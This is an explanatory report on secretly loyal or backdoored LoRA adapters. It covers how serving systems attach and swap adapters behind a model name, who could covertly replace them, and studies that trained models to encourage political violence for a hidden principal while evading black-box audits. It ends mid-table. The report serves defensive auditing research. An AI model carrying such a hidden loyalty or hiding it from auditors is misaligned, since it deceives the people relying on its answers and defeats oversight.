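# Hidden loyalties in swappable fine-tuned adapters for AI models

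## What an adapter is and what it means for one to carry a loyalty

An adapter is a small file of trained numbers that changes how a language model behaves while attached to it, without altering the model's own files. Companies use adapters to fit one general-purpose model to many jobs, such as drafting a hospital's letters or running a bank's help desk. An adapter can also carry a hidden loyalty, which means it biases the model's answers in favour of a particular person, company or state without the knowledge of the people who rely on those answers. Researchers have begun to build such adapters to find out how hard they are to detect.

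Suppose a government agency wants a language model to compare contractors' bids. Its auditors question a model for weeks, find nothing wrong and approve it. The supplier then runs the approved model on its own servers and attaches an adapter, trained to teach the model the agency's forms. If the agency later compares the model's files with the approved ones, they will match exactly. But the answers the staff read come from the model and the adapter together. If the adapter favours one contractor in close decisions, the audit will have missed it, because the auditors tested the model without the adapter.

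The base model is the model the auditors approved. The adapted model is the base model plus whatever adapter is in use, and the agency's staff only talk to the adapted model. A base model in this sense is usually already a finished chat assistant, although many researchers use the term only for a model before its chat training.

### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of matrix multiplications, which end in a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Most of the model's weights are the entries of those matrices, and training sets their values. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller collection of examples, so that it learns a task, a tone or a habit. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each variant is a complete copy of the model. One copy of GPT-3,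 OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has become the commonest kind of adapter. They guessed that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is simple compared with the model itself, in the sense that a few independent directions can express most of it. So they left each original matrix alone and trained only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

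W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original weight matrix, with d rows and k columns, and it stays fixed throughout. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. Multiplying BA by α/r, where α is a constant the trainer picks in advance, and adding the result to W₀ entry by entry gives W, the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses a rank of 16 and an α of 32 for its test models, so α/r is 2 and BA counts double. Changing α afterwards changes the model's behaviour, even though A and B stay the same.

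When the input x, a list of k numbers, reaches the matrix, the base model still computes W₀x. The adapter multiplies x by A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then by B, which expands those to d numbers. The result is scaled and added to W₀x. At this matrix, the adapter can therefore respond to at most r independent features of the input and change the output in at most r independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first, and training changes only A and B.

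A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of several billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 update to it needs 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers for B and as many again for A. The total is 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the original matrix. A rank-r update to a d × k matrix holds r(d + k) numbers, while the matrix itself holds dk, so doubling the rank doubles the file size.

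Hu and colleagues discuss three methods related to LoRA. The first inserts small extra layers between the model's own, and they use the word "adapter" only for these layers. The second trains vectors that take up part of the input. The third retrains only the bias terms, which are the constants that a layer adds to its result.

The evidence suggests that even a correction of less than one per cent can do much harm. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized collections of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, provided that the adapter covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for correct answers, even rank 1 was enough, because the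 rewards carry little information. About 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield about one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in all, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's model of eight billion weights, has about three million numbers in which to store them.

LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the training data exceed the adapter's capacity. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) also found that even when the two methods perform equally well, they leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. Neither point should reassure the agency much. A preference for one contractor surely takes less capacity to learn than competence at mathematics.

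More direct evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used rank-64 adapters to train fourteen hidden behaviours into a model with 70 billion weights. Each resulting model showed its trained behaviour more strongly than the original model did. One of the fourteen behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Researchers call models like these "model organisms" because they are deliberately given a known flaw to test whether detection methods can find it.

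### What counts as a secret loyalty

Concern about such models grew out of concern about concentrated power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that AI far more capable than today's could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state without the support of soldiers and officials, which every coup so far has needed. One of the three risk factors they named was AI systems that, like a human spy, appear to serve an institution while advancing somebody else's interests.

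Kwon and colleagues turned this worry into a research programme in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). They define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short account of the same paper, adds that somebody must have caused this intentionally. The principal can be a person, an organisation or a role, such as whoever is president at the time. "Loyalty" here means a disposition that shows up in what the model produces, and it need not imply any feeling.

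The agenda describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Breadth of activation is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows, from a trigger the attacker fixed in advance to a model continuously assessing its situation for chances to help the principal. Breadth of action is the range of things the model may then do, from one prescribed act to whatever it judges best. An adapter at the agency would be narrow on both dimensions if it raised a bid's score by ten points whenever a certain reference number appeared in the bid. If it were broad on both, the adapted model would treat every document as a possible chance to help its contractor and vary its methods, such as writing a kinder summary in one document and leaving a complaint out of another. A loyalty can also be narrow on one dimension and broad on the other. For example, a password might activate the loyalty, after which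 the model would choose for itself how to help the principal.

A hidden behaviour's activation condition is the set of circumstances in which it appears. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty as one that makes outputs favouring the principal measurably more likely than in the baseline model, but only when the activation condition holds. They also require that somebody installed the loyalty before deployment, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm once active. Their definition suits adapters because the baseline, which must lack the loyalty, can be the base model that the agency approved.

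Three neighbouring things are easy to confuse with a secret loyalty.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger, typically a fixed response to a fixed phrase. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), Kwon gives the example of a model that inserts vulnerable code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2026. The attacker has specified that behaviour, whereas with a secret loyalty, on Kwon's account, the attacker specifies a goal and the model must work out how to serve it. The model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and pick an action. This is much harder for a model than producing a fixed response, and Kwon expects it to take more training data as well.

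Kwon's distinction between backdoors and loyalties is less sharp than it sounds. The adapter that adds ten points whenever it sees a reference number is a backdoor by any definition, but it also counts as a narrow loyalty in the agenda's own classification. Lamerton and Roger instead describe a spectrum, which runs from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow loyalties to general ones as the harmful behaviour covers more circumstances. Their spectrum is more useful for adapters, since a cheated buyer will hardly care whether the model responded to a fixed trigger or planned the harm. Kwon's distinction matters more to the person searching for the problem, because a method that looks for a fixed trigger won't work on a model that decides case by case.

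A disclosed customisation may favour somebody just as strongly. For example, the agency's adapter might give extra credit to small local firms because the published procurement rules require it, and the adapter's documentation might say so. Bidders could then object to the preference, journalists could write about it and a court could strike it down. Kwon and colleagues make the same point about instructions in a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an open loyalty, whereas a secret one is designed to escape them.

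*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes concealment from the other legitimate actors, "including the AI developer". That wording suits a model with a single maker, but an adapter and its base model can have different makers. The company that trained the base model may not know the adapter exists, while the supplier that trained the adapter may know exactly what it does and not disclose it. If the supplier says nothing, the loyalty remains hidden from the agency, even if the base model's developer reports no problems.

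The last related case is an accidental bias. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several reasons a model might come to favour its maker without anyone intending it: loyalty to one's creator is a simple idea, it is common among the people and fictional characters in the training text, and it may happen to coincide with what the training rewards. The essay rates accidental loyalties as less worrying than deliberate ones because no schemer is waiting to exploit them and a chief executive who discovered one would be more likely to report it.

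The same essay points out that if accidental loyalties are common, they make deliberate ones harder to identify. If an auditor finds that the agency's adapter favours one contractor, the cause could be a bribe, or a training set in which that contractor happened to write most of the good bids. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in the training data and logs, and whoever trained the adapter holds those.

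### Why adapters change the problem

In 2025 Forethought judged it very difficult to train a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the training takes a lot of technical work. An adapter lowers that barrier because its maker can work from outside the company that built the base model. The maker needs only a copy of the weights, or a service that trains on them, and some influence over which adapters are attached later.

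LoRA also needs less memory, storage and computation than full fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, applied to two of the matrices in each attention layer, the finished adapter took up about 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the model's size. Storing the base model and a hundred such adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Thinking Machines estimated that each training pass with LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation that full fine-tuning does.

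Because an adapter file is so small, an operator can swap it quickly for another while the base model stays in memory. Some serving systems also apply different adapters to different requests. So even if the agency manages to test one adapter, a different one may be in use the next day.

A loyalty in an adapter has less reach than one in the base model, however, because it affects only the requests that the adapter serves. A loyalty in the base model affects everyone who uses the model, and in the coup scenario it passes from one generation of systems to the next. The adapter's narrower reach may still be all that someone needs to influence a single ministry.

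Separability also helps the defender. As long as nobody has merged the adapter (permanently added BA to the base weights), every change the supplier made through it sits in one small file. An inspector with access to that file can examine it on its own, or ask the model the same questions with and without the adapter.

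## How serving systems attach an adapter to a request

When a clerk at the agency asks the model to summarise a bid, the agency's software sends the supplier's server the text of the request and the name of a model, such as "tender-forms". The server maps that name to the base model plus one particular adapter file. The clerk doesn't choose the adapter and probably never sees the name. Whoever controls this mapping can switch the adapter without changing the base model that the auditors approved.

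### From a name to a file

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the guide to adapters in an open-source program for running language models on servers, describes the usual arrangement. A request names an adapter in the field where it would otherwise name an ordinary model. For each adapter the server holds a readable name, an identifying number and the location of the file.

Commercial hosts work in much the same way. At Fireworks, the caller joins the adapter's name to the name of the deployment, the particular running copy of the base model. Together AI's *Serve multiple LoRA adapters on one endpoint* describes a simpler method, in which the adapter's name alone is enough to route the request. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for distributing requests across servers, requires the adapter's name to match exactly, including capitalization, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*.

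The name may pass through a router before it reaches these servers. The Gateway API Inference Extension, an add-on for the cluster-management software Kubernetes, lets an operator write a rule that replaces one model name with another. In an example from the extension's *Adapter Rollout*, 90% of requests for a restaurant-review model go to version 1 of its adapter and 10% go to version 2. llm-d's *Adapter Rollout* gives the same procedure for another serving system. Operators use such splits to test an update on a small share of traffic before committing to it.

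With a split like this, an auditor who sends 20 test questions has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never reaching version 2, if the router picks a version independently for each request. A sample response in the Gateway API Inference Extension guide includes the versioned name, so a programmer who reads that field could notice the change, but a clerk who reads a summary on a web form could not.

A serving system can apply an adapter that the request doesn't name. Certain models that accept speech as well as text need an adapter whenever a recording is present, so vLLM lets the operator register a default adapter for each type of input. But vLLM applies only one adapter per request, and if a request contains two types of input that each have a default, it applies neither. Adding a picture to a request that contains a recording could therefore prevent vLLM from applying the recording's default adapter.

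The opposite failure also happens, where a request specifies an adapter but the base model answers without it. NVIDIA lists this as a known problem and advises operators to check that the names match and that the machine handling the request has loaded the adapter. At Fireworks, a customer can ask for a hardware configuration that nobody has validated for that exact version of the base model. The system then drops the configuration without an error message, and the customer may get base-model behaviour with no obvious cause. An auditor in this position would unknowingly be testing the base model, so a clean result would not be evidence about the adapter. Before looking for a hidden preference, the auditor should confirm that the adapter has some effect, for instance by asking about the agency's forms, which the base model has never seen.

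Once the server has matched the name to an adapter, it gets the file from its own disk, from cloud storage such as Amazon's S3, or from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models. NVIDIA's software can fetch from all three and keeps a local copy of whatever it downloads. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) says adapters also reach production inside container images (packaged software ready to run) and as attachments to proposed code changes. It says companies virus-scan programs and sign container images, but "nobody does either" to an adapter file. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but companies do seem to treat adapters as harmless data.

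Servers check whether an adapter fits, so an adapter that favours one contractor would pass all of the following checks. Together AI requires the adapter's base model to match the one that is running, and the same account must own both the adapter and the endpoint (the address at which a running model accepts requests). Dynamo fails to load an adapter whose rank exceeds the operator's limit. For one family of models, a vLLM option relies on the operator to declare the adapter file's layout and doesn't inspect the file, so a wrong declaration produces garbage output with no error at loading.

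### How one base model serves many adapters

Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, recommended merging an adapter into the base weights before use, so that the model runs at its normal speed. To switch adapters, they proposed subtracting one adapter's update from the weights and adding the next one's. This works when a server can handle requests for one adapter at a time. A busy server can't do this efficiently, because merged weights serve only one adapter at a time and a graphics processor (GPU) is efficient only when it processes many requests at once.

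The alternative is to leave the base weights alone and compute each adapter's correction, (α/r)B(Ax), separately. Suppose that three requests reach a weight matrix together. One uses the agency's adapter, another uses a bank's, and the last uses the base model alone. With s standing for α/r, the three outputs are:

y₁ = W₀x₁ + s₁B₁(A₁x₁)

y₂ = W₀x₂ + s₂B₂(A₂x₂)

y₃ = W₀x₃

Because W₀ is the same in every line, the server can put x₁, x₂ and x₃ side by side and multiply them all by W₀ in one operation, reading the large matrix from memory only once. This produces a separate list of numbers for each request (W₀x₁, W₀x₂ and W₀x₃). The server then computes the two small corrections and adds each to the list for its request.

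The corrections add little computation if the server computes Ax first and then multiplies the result by B. For a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this adds less than 1% to the work of computing W₀x. Computing BA first would take 16 times as many multiplications as W₀x and produce another full-sized matrix for every adapter.

The corrected output becomes the input to the next layer, so an early correction affects every later calculation. The server never produces the base model's answer, and nobody can divide the finished text into a part from the base model and a part from the adapter. Anyone who wants to know how the base model would have answered has to send the request again without the adapter.

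*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) built this arithmetic into a working server. Punica, another system from the same time, separated the base and adapter calculations in the same way, and S-LoRA built on some of its code. S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory, which is much larger than the GPU's, and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch of requests needs. While the GPU works on one batch, S-LoRA checks the queue and fetches the adapters for the next. A request can join the batch whenever there is room and leaves as soon as its answer is complete, so the agency's request might share a GPU with a dozen strangers' adapters while the model writes a single paragraph.

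Sheng and colleagues tested the system on Llama-7B, a model with seven billion weights, using rank-8 adapters on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. It completed 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Running separate merged copies of the model gave 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Adding adapters slowed the system only slightly because the number active at once depends on the batch, not on the total in storage. Merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the GPU sat partly idle during each switch.

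*LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described LoRAX, an open-source server from Predibase that added on-demand loading of adapters. When a request specifies an adapter that isn't in memory, LoRAX fetches it from storage while other requests continue, and it later moves idle adapters from the GPU to main memory or disk. Within a batch, it uses masks (patterns that switch parts of a calculation off) so that each request gets only its own adapter. Predibase used LoRAX to run a public website with 25 adapters for the seven-billion-weight model Mistral-7B on a single GPU.

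To isolate the delay caused by switching adapters, Zhao and colleagues reduced each request to one token (a word or piece of a word) in and one token out. The average wait was 192 milliseconds with a single user of the base model and 199 milliseconds with 100 users and 25 adapters. Real requests are longer and slow down as the number of users grows, but a user could not practically notice an adapter swap from a seven-millisecond difference.

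### How widely operators use adapters

In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) analysed a week of traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company that serves millions of customers. The company had over a thousand adapters in production, and the most popular base models each had hundreds. They estimate that an adapter is about 1% of the size of its base model, so a 200-gigabyte model would have adapters of about 2 gigabytes each, and 500 of them would fill a terabyte.

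That is too much to keep in the memory of every server, so each server holds some of the adapters. Where they are placed also affects speed. When a rank-8 adapter shared a server with a rank-128 one, the slowest 5% of its requests waited at least 84% longer for the first word than they did among other rank-8 requests. The system Jaiswal and colleagues propose moves adapters between servers as demand changes and lets one server read an adapter directly from another's memory. An inspector who examined one machine in such a cluster would find only the adapters on it at the time.

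Traffic was also very uneven. For one base model in one region, five adapters handled more than 70% of the week's requests, while each of the others handled far less than 1%. A company that audited only its five busiest adapters could truthfully report covering most of its traffic, but it would have skipped hundreds of adapters, probably including any made for a single government agency.

The commercial services host fewer adapters per customer. Together AI allows 5 or 16 on each endpoint, depending on the base model, and the feature is in beta. Adapter sizes vary with rank and model. *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide from the Kubernetes serving system KServe, lists 50 to 500 megabytes as typical.

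*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) announced that outside developers could train LoRA adapters for the language model that runs on Apple's phones and laptops, but Apple has since withdrawn this option. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, and developers were to host their adapters on a server, from which each user's device would download the right one. Developers had to train a new adapter for each version of the base model and needed Apple's permission to release one in an app. A notice now on the same page says that the last version of the training toolkit doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for an update in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's forum, the reply was that Apple is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".

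Developers' adapters therefore remain only on devices that still run version 26. It is less clear whether Apple's own features use adapters on the device. When Apple announced its third generation of models in June 2026, it mentioned adapters only for an image model that runs on its servers, which uses them for particular kinds of photo editing. One of the new on-device language models loads different weights for different prompts, but those weights are part of the model itself and developers can't replace them.

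### What an inspector can find afterwards

Suppose a losing bidder complains, and an inspector visits the supplier a month after another bidder won the contract. How much the inspector can learn depends heavily on how the supplier attached the adapter.

The easiest servers to inspect are those that load all their adapters at startup, as KServe does. A configuration file lists each adapter's name and address, and nobody can add another while the server runs. Requests can still switch between the listed adapters, with a delay of one to five milliseconds. The startup logs name the adapters, and the server has read-only access to adapters on a shared storage volume. The inspector can compare the configuration with the logs and copy each adapter file for testing.

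The configuration, though, gives only the adapter's address. KServe's examples point to a repository on Hugging Face or a folder in cloud storage without naming a version. If somebody replaces the file there, the next restart can load a different adapter even though the configuration hasn't changed, so the inspector should copy the file from the running server as well as from its source. Server settings can also make the same file behave differently on two servers. vLLM, for example, lets an operator restrict adapters to certain parts of the base model.

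Loading adapters while the server runs makes inspection much harder. Together AI advertises changing which adapter handles traffic without redeploying the model. vLLM can replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, a feature meant for reinforcement learning, where training continuously produces new versions. It can also look for an unknown adapter when a request first names it.

These systems can list the adapters currently loaded. Together AI's list gives the names of the adapter and the endpoint. With the newer configuration format, vLLM's list adds the base model and the adapter's location. Neither list records past changes, so if somebody swapped the agency's adapter on the day the bids came in and restored the original that evening, the list a month later would look normal. The inspector would need a log that tied each answer to a particular adapter file, which the supplier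 must have started keeping before the complaint.

vLLM's developers warn that loading adapters at runtime carries security risks and "should not be used in production unless it is an isolated, fully trusted environment". Runtime loading is off by default, and they call downloading adapters from remote sites insecure. They also list loading and unloading among the server operations that "can alter model behavior". An access key can protect these two functions, but it leaves many other sensitive functions on the same server open, and the developers advise operators not to rely on the key alone.

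Commercial hosts nevertheless sell runtime loading as an ordinary convenience. They can reasonably reply that they have added controls a bare vLLM server lacks. Together AI, for example, requires the same account to own both the adapter and the endpoint. But isolating a server only keeps outsiders away, and a supplier that wants to favour a contractor is a trusted party.

If the supplier has merged the adapter, the served model contains no separate adapter to examine. Fireworks recommends merging for customers with a single adapter and does it automatically at deployment. It says the merged model matches a fully trained model in speed and memory use. The customer can still download the original adapter from their account, so the inspector may recover it with the customer's help. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the unnamed company in the October 2025 traffic study merge its five busiest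 adapters and give them their own servers. The adapters with the most users would then have no separate file in service.

Merging does leave a useful trace, because the served weights no longer match the approved base model. An inspector who obtains both sets of weights can subtract the base weights from the served ones. If the supplier merged a single LoRA adapter and changed nothing else, the difference at each matrix is (α/r)BA, whose rank is no higher than the adapter's. That would reveal the adapter's whole effect, though not the original A and B, since many pairs of matrices have the same product. In practice, rounding makes the difference inexact. Fireworks, for instance, can merge at 16-bit precision and then compress the weights to 8 bits for serving, which introduces small errors throughout each matrix. If the supplier merged several adapters, subtraction gives only the sum of their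 changes.

### Who can change the adapter behind a name

Several people can make "tender-forms" point to a different adapter, most of them without much technical skill. In the table, the customer is the company that rents a running model from a hosting provider. If the agency's supplier rents a model this way, the supplier is the customer and the agency's clerks are the users.

| Who | Access needed | What the user sees |
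|---|---|---|
| Adapter's author | Permission to replace the file at the address from which the server loads it | The same name; the change takes effect the next time the server downloads the file |
| Customer | Its own account with the provider | The customer's application, which looks the same as before |
| Provider's staff | Permission to edit the server's settings, its routing rules or the stored adapters | The same name, although a technical field in the response may show a new version |
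| Provider's management | Authority over staff who have that permission | The same name, perhaps with a notice of a routine update |
| Intruder | A stolen account, write access to the storage, or a way to reach the server's control functions | The same name, unless the change causes errors |

An adapter's author has the least control over when a change to it takes effect. A server with a local copy may keep using the old file for months after the author replaces it in the public repository, and an author who has handed the file to a provider and can't access the provider's storage can't change it at all. But an author who meant to install a loyalty would more likely put it in the first version, and then wouldn't need to change the file later.

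A customer needs no special access to attach a biased adapter, because choosing the adapter is part of the service it pays for. Together AI's ownership rule prevents one customer from attaching an adapter to another's endpoint, so an outsider would first have to take over the customer's account. The rule doesn't protect the customer's own users from a biased adapter that the customer attaches itself, and to the provider this looks exactly like attaching an improved one.

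Staff at the provider can redirect requests with ordinary maintenance tools. For example, the Gateway API Inference Extension describes its traffic-splitting rules as a way to roll out adapter updates gradually, but an employee could use the same kind of rule to send part of the agency's traffic to an adapter the agency never approved. Requiring a second employee to approve each change would make this riskier for someone acting alone. Management can get around this requirement by ordering both employees to cooperate, or by telling them the change is an improvement, which they would have little reason to doubt. Managers usually also decide which records the company keeps and for how long.

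An intruder has to get in and then avoid notice, and is the only one of the five with no legitimate reason to touch the adapters. The change may therefore stand out, for example as an adapter on the server with no matching entry in the company's record of approved updates. The company can only check this if it keeps such a record somewhere the intruder can't edit it.

A programmer with direct access can request the server's list of models and read the model name in each response, but both come from the operator's own system and show what the operator has configured. The clerks at the agency can't check even these, because they see only the supplier's application. The supplier also trained the adapter, chose the hosting arrangement and employs the people who maintain the application. Its internal approvals might stop a rogue engineer, but they can't protect the agency if the supplier itself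 wants a particular contractor to win.

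## Loyalties and backdoors that researchers have trained into adapters

A supplier that wanted a particular contractor to win would need an adapter that favours that contractor in the right cases and otherwise behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger have trained adapters with this kind of conditional loyalty, but to a politician their paper doesn't name. The activation condition is evidence that the user holds extreme views that would help the politician if the user acted on them. When the condition is met, the adapted model encourages the user to act, even through sabotage or political violence. In every other conversation, it is meant to answer like an ordinary assistant.

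Lamerton and Roger trained adapters for three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They call the results the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. Whether these models were the first depends on how the term is defined, because the AuditBench collection, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, already contained models with a subtle preference for Russia's interests. But Lamerton and Roger measured more closely when the loyalty appears and how much an auditor has to know to find it.

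### How reliably the loyalty appeared

The researchers tested each adapted model on 200 conversations in which the condition held, 200 in which it was absent (because the user had no extreme views, or had extreme views against the politician), and 100 in which an extreme user supported someone else. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every turn. The researchers counted a conversation as an activation if the trained behaviour appeared in at least one turn.

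| Size of base model | Loyalty appeared when it should | No loyalty when the condition was absent | No loyalty when the politician was a different one | Divergence from the base model on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 nats |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 nats |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 nats |

The loyalty therefore appeared in about 140 of the 200 conversations where it should have, and in at most five of the 200 where the condition was absent. The researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand and agreed with Claude on 45. In the other five, Claude had reported the loyalty where they found none, so the true activation rate is probably a little below 70%. Claude also declined to score some turns, mostly in conversations with extreme users, and including these could add at most 3.5 percentage points to the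 rate.

The last column shows how far each adapter moved the model on ordinary chat. If P(v) is the base model's probability that the next token will be v, and Q(v) is the adapted model's, the divergence at that point in a reply is

KL = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Lamerton and Roger averaged the divergence over replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A value of 0.0043 nats means that a token drawn from the base model's probabilities was typically about 0.4% more likely under the base model than under the adapted one. Nobody would notice this by reading the replies.

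An average can hide rare events, though. If one conversation in 10,000 met the activation condition, and the two models diverged there by 2 nats per token, this would add only 0.0002 nats to the average. A low divergence shows that an adapter barely changes the model's responses in ordinary conversation, which is also what somebody hiding a loyalty would aim for. An adapter with no hidden loyalty that had taught the model the agency's forms might well diverge more.

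For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a cruder adapter for the 7-billion-weight model. Its loyalty appeared more often when it should (77%), but it also appeared in 22% of the conversations where the condition was absent and in 19% of those about other politicians. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another, and it tended to appear most often with politicians who resembled the intended one. Most of the errors where the condition was absent involved users with extreme views who opposed the principal. The loyalty appeared in 39% of those conversations, but in only 5% of those where the user held no extreme views. A crude loyalty to a contractor might similarly extend to firms like it. The agency would then have a better chance of noticing something odd, but a harder time working out who was behind it.

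### What auditors could find

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they knew less than they did. They defined five levels of knowledge and wrote prompts for each. The table gives the best result that any technique achieved with fixed prompts on any of the three main adapted models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
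| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As at level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As at level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 (the "ceiling") | Both the activation condition and the principal | 33% |

The auditor could use five techniques: asking the model outright about its loyalty, writing the beginning of its answer, writing the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad, dropping the chat format and having the model continue raw text, or letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts per level, and the model answered each prompt three times.

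At levels 1 to 3, none of the three main models' 1,350 answers counted as a detection. That is a strong result for these prompts, but there were only 50 different prompts at each level, and the scoring was strict. An answer counted only if it named the politician, gave the right activation condition and described or showed encouragement of extreme acts. An answer that gave only the politician's name would have counted as a miss, although a real auditor would surely have wanted to know more.

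The researchers had good reason to be strict, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden loyalties. A judging model flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and the researchers rejected 35 after reading them. They could do this only because they knew the true loyalty. An auditor who knew only the principal would have no sure way to tell real confessions from invented ones. The researchers checked by hand only the answers the judge had flagged, so any real confession it missed was not counted.

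The zero at level 3 is the most surprising result, since the auditor there knows exactly when the loyalty appears. But most of these techniques ask the model to describe itself. Questions about its loyalties didn't reveal this one, even though it appeared in 70% of the conversations that put the model in the right situation. For the agency, this suggests giving the model realistic bids to score and spending less effort on asking whether it has a favourite.

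Lamerton and Roger describe detection at level 4 as low, which is true of the rate per answer. The highest rate was 17%, or five answers out of 30, when the auditor asked the 7-billion-weight model directly. But an auditor needs only one convincing answer and would have had five here. The untrained models gave none at any level. The agency also has an advantage over most auditors, because the possible principals are the bidders and it has a list of them.

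Fixed prompts don't allow follow-up questions, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic in which one model plays a series of users and holds long conversations with the model under test. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. They read the conversations from levels 1 to 3 and found that the loyalty never appeared. Petri's scores for worrying behaviour were barely different between the adapted and untrained models until the ceiling.

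At the ceiling, Petri activated the loyalty in 40% of its audits of the smallest model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits without any adapter. The trained behaviour is helping an extremist with a harmful request, and weak models often help with harmful requests anyway. The sample is also small. With only twenty runs, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 61%.

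In an earlier version of the study, which used five Petri runs per model at each level, Lamerton and Roger noticed that the models with the narrow loyalty usually behaved better than the untrained ones. An auditor comparing the two could have concluded that the adapter made the model safer.

An auditor can test whether a suspicious behaviour favours one person by swapping in other names. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-weight model and the fixed prompts at the ceiling. They detected the loyalty in 18% of answers for the true principal and in 4% to 8% for four other politicians. In principle, an auditor could try every combination of plausible principal and plausible condition, though Lamerton and Roger consider a broad search prohibitively expensive. With ten bidders, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the agency would need 10,000 conversations.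 That might be affordable for a large contract, but a more serious problem is that the 50 conditions may not include the right one.

The results from AuditBench are more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigating model question each of their 56 models, using a fixed amount of text, and then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which collected the tested model's continuations of many different raw texts. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, were easier to find than a narrow loyalty because they appeared in ordinary conversation. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

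One AuditBench behaviour is quite close to a narrow loyalty: the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed it. When the investigator had the model write the users' messages as well, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger's version of this technique never worked below level 4. However, they used ten prompts, while the AuditBench tool could generate up to 100 situations at a time, so some of their failures may be due to the smaller search. Both AuditBench versions also had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing.

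Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, which might find traces inside the model that its answers don't show.

### What the training data revealed

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more adapters for the 7-billion-weight model on mixtures of conversations, of which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% taught the loyalty. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations where it was meant to. They then drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5.

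| Share of conversations that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, how many taught the loyalty |
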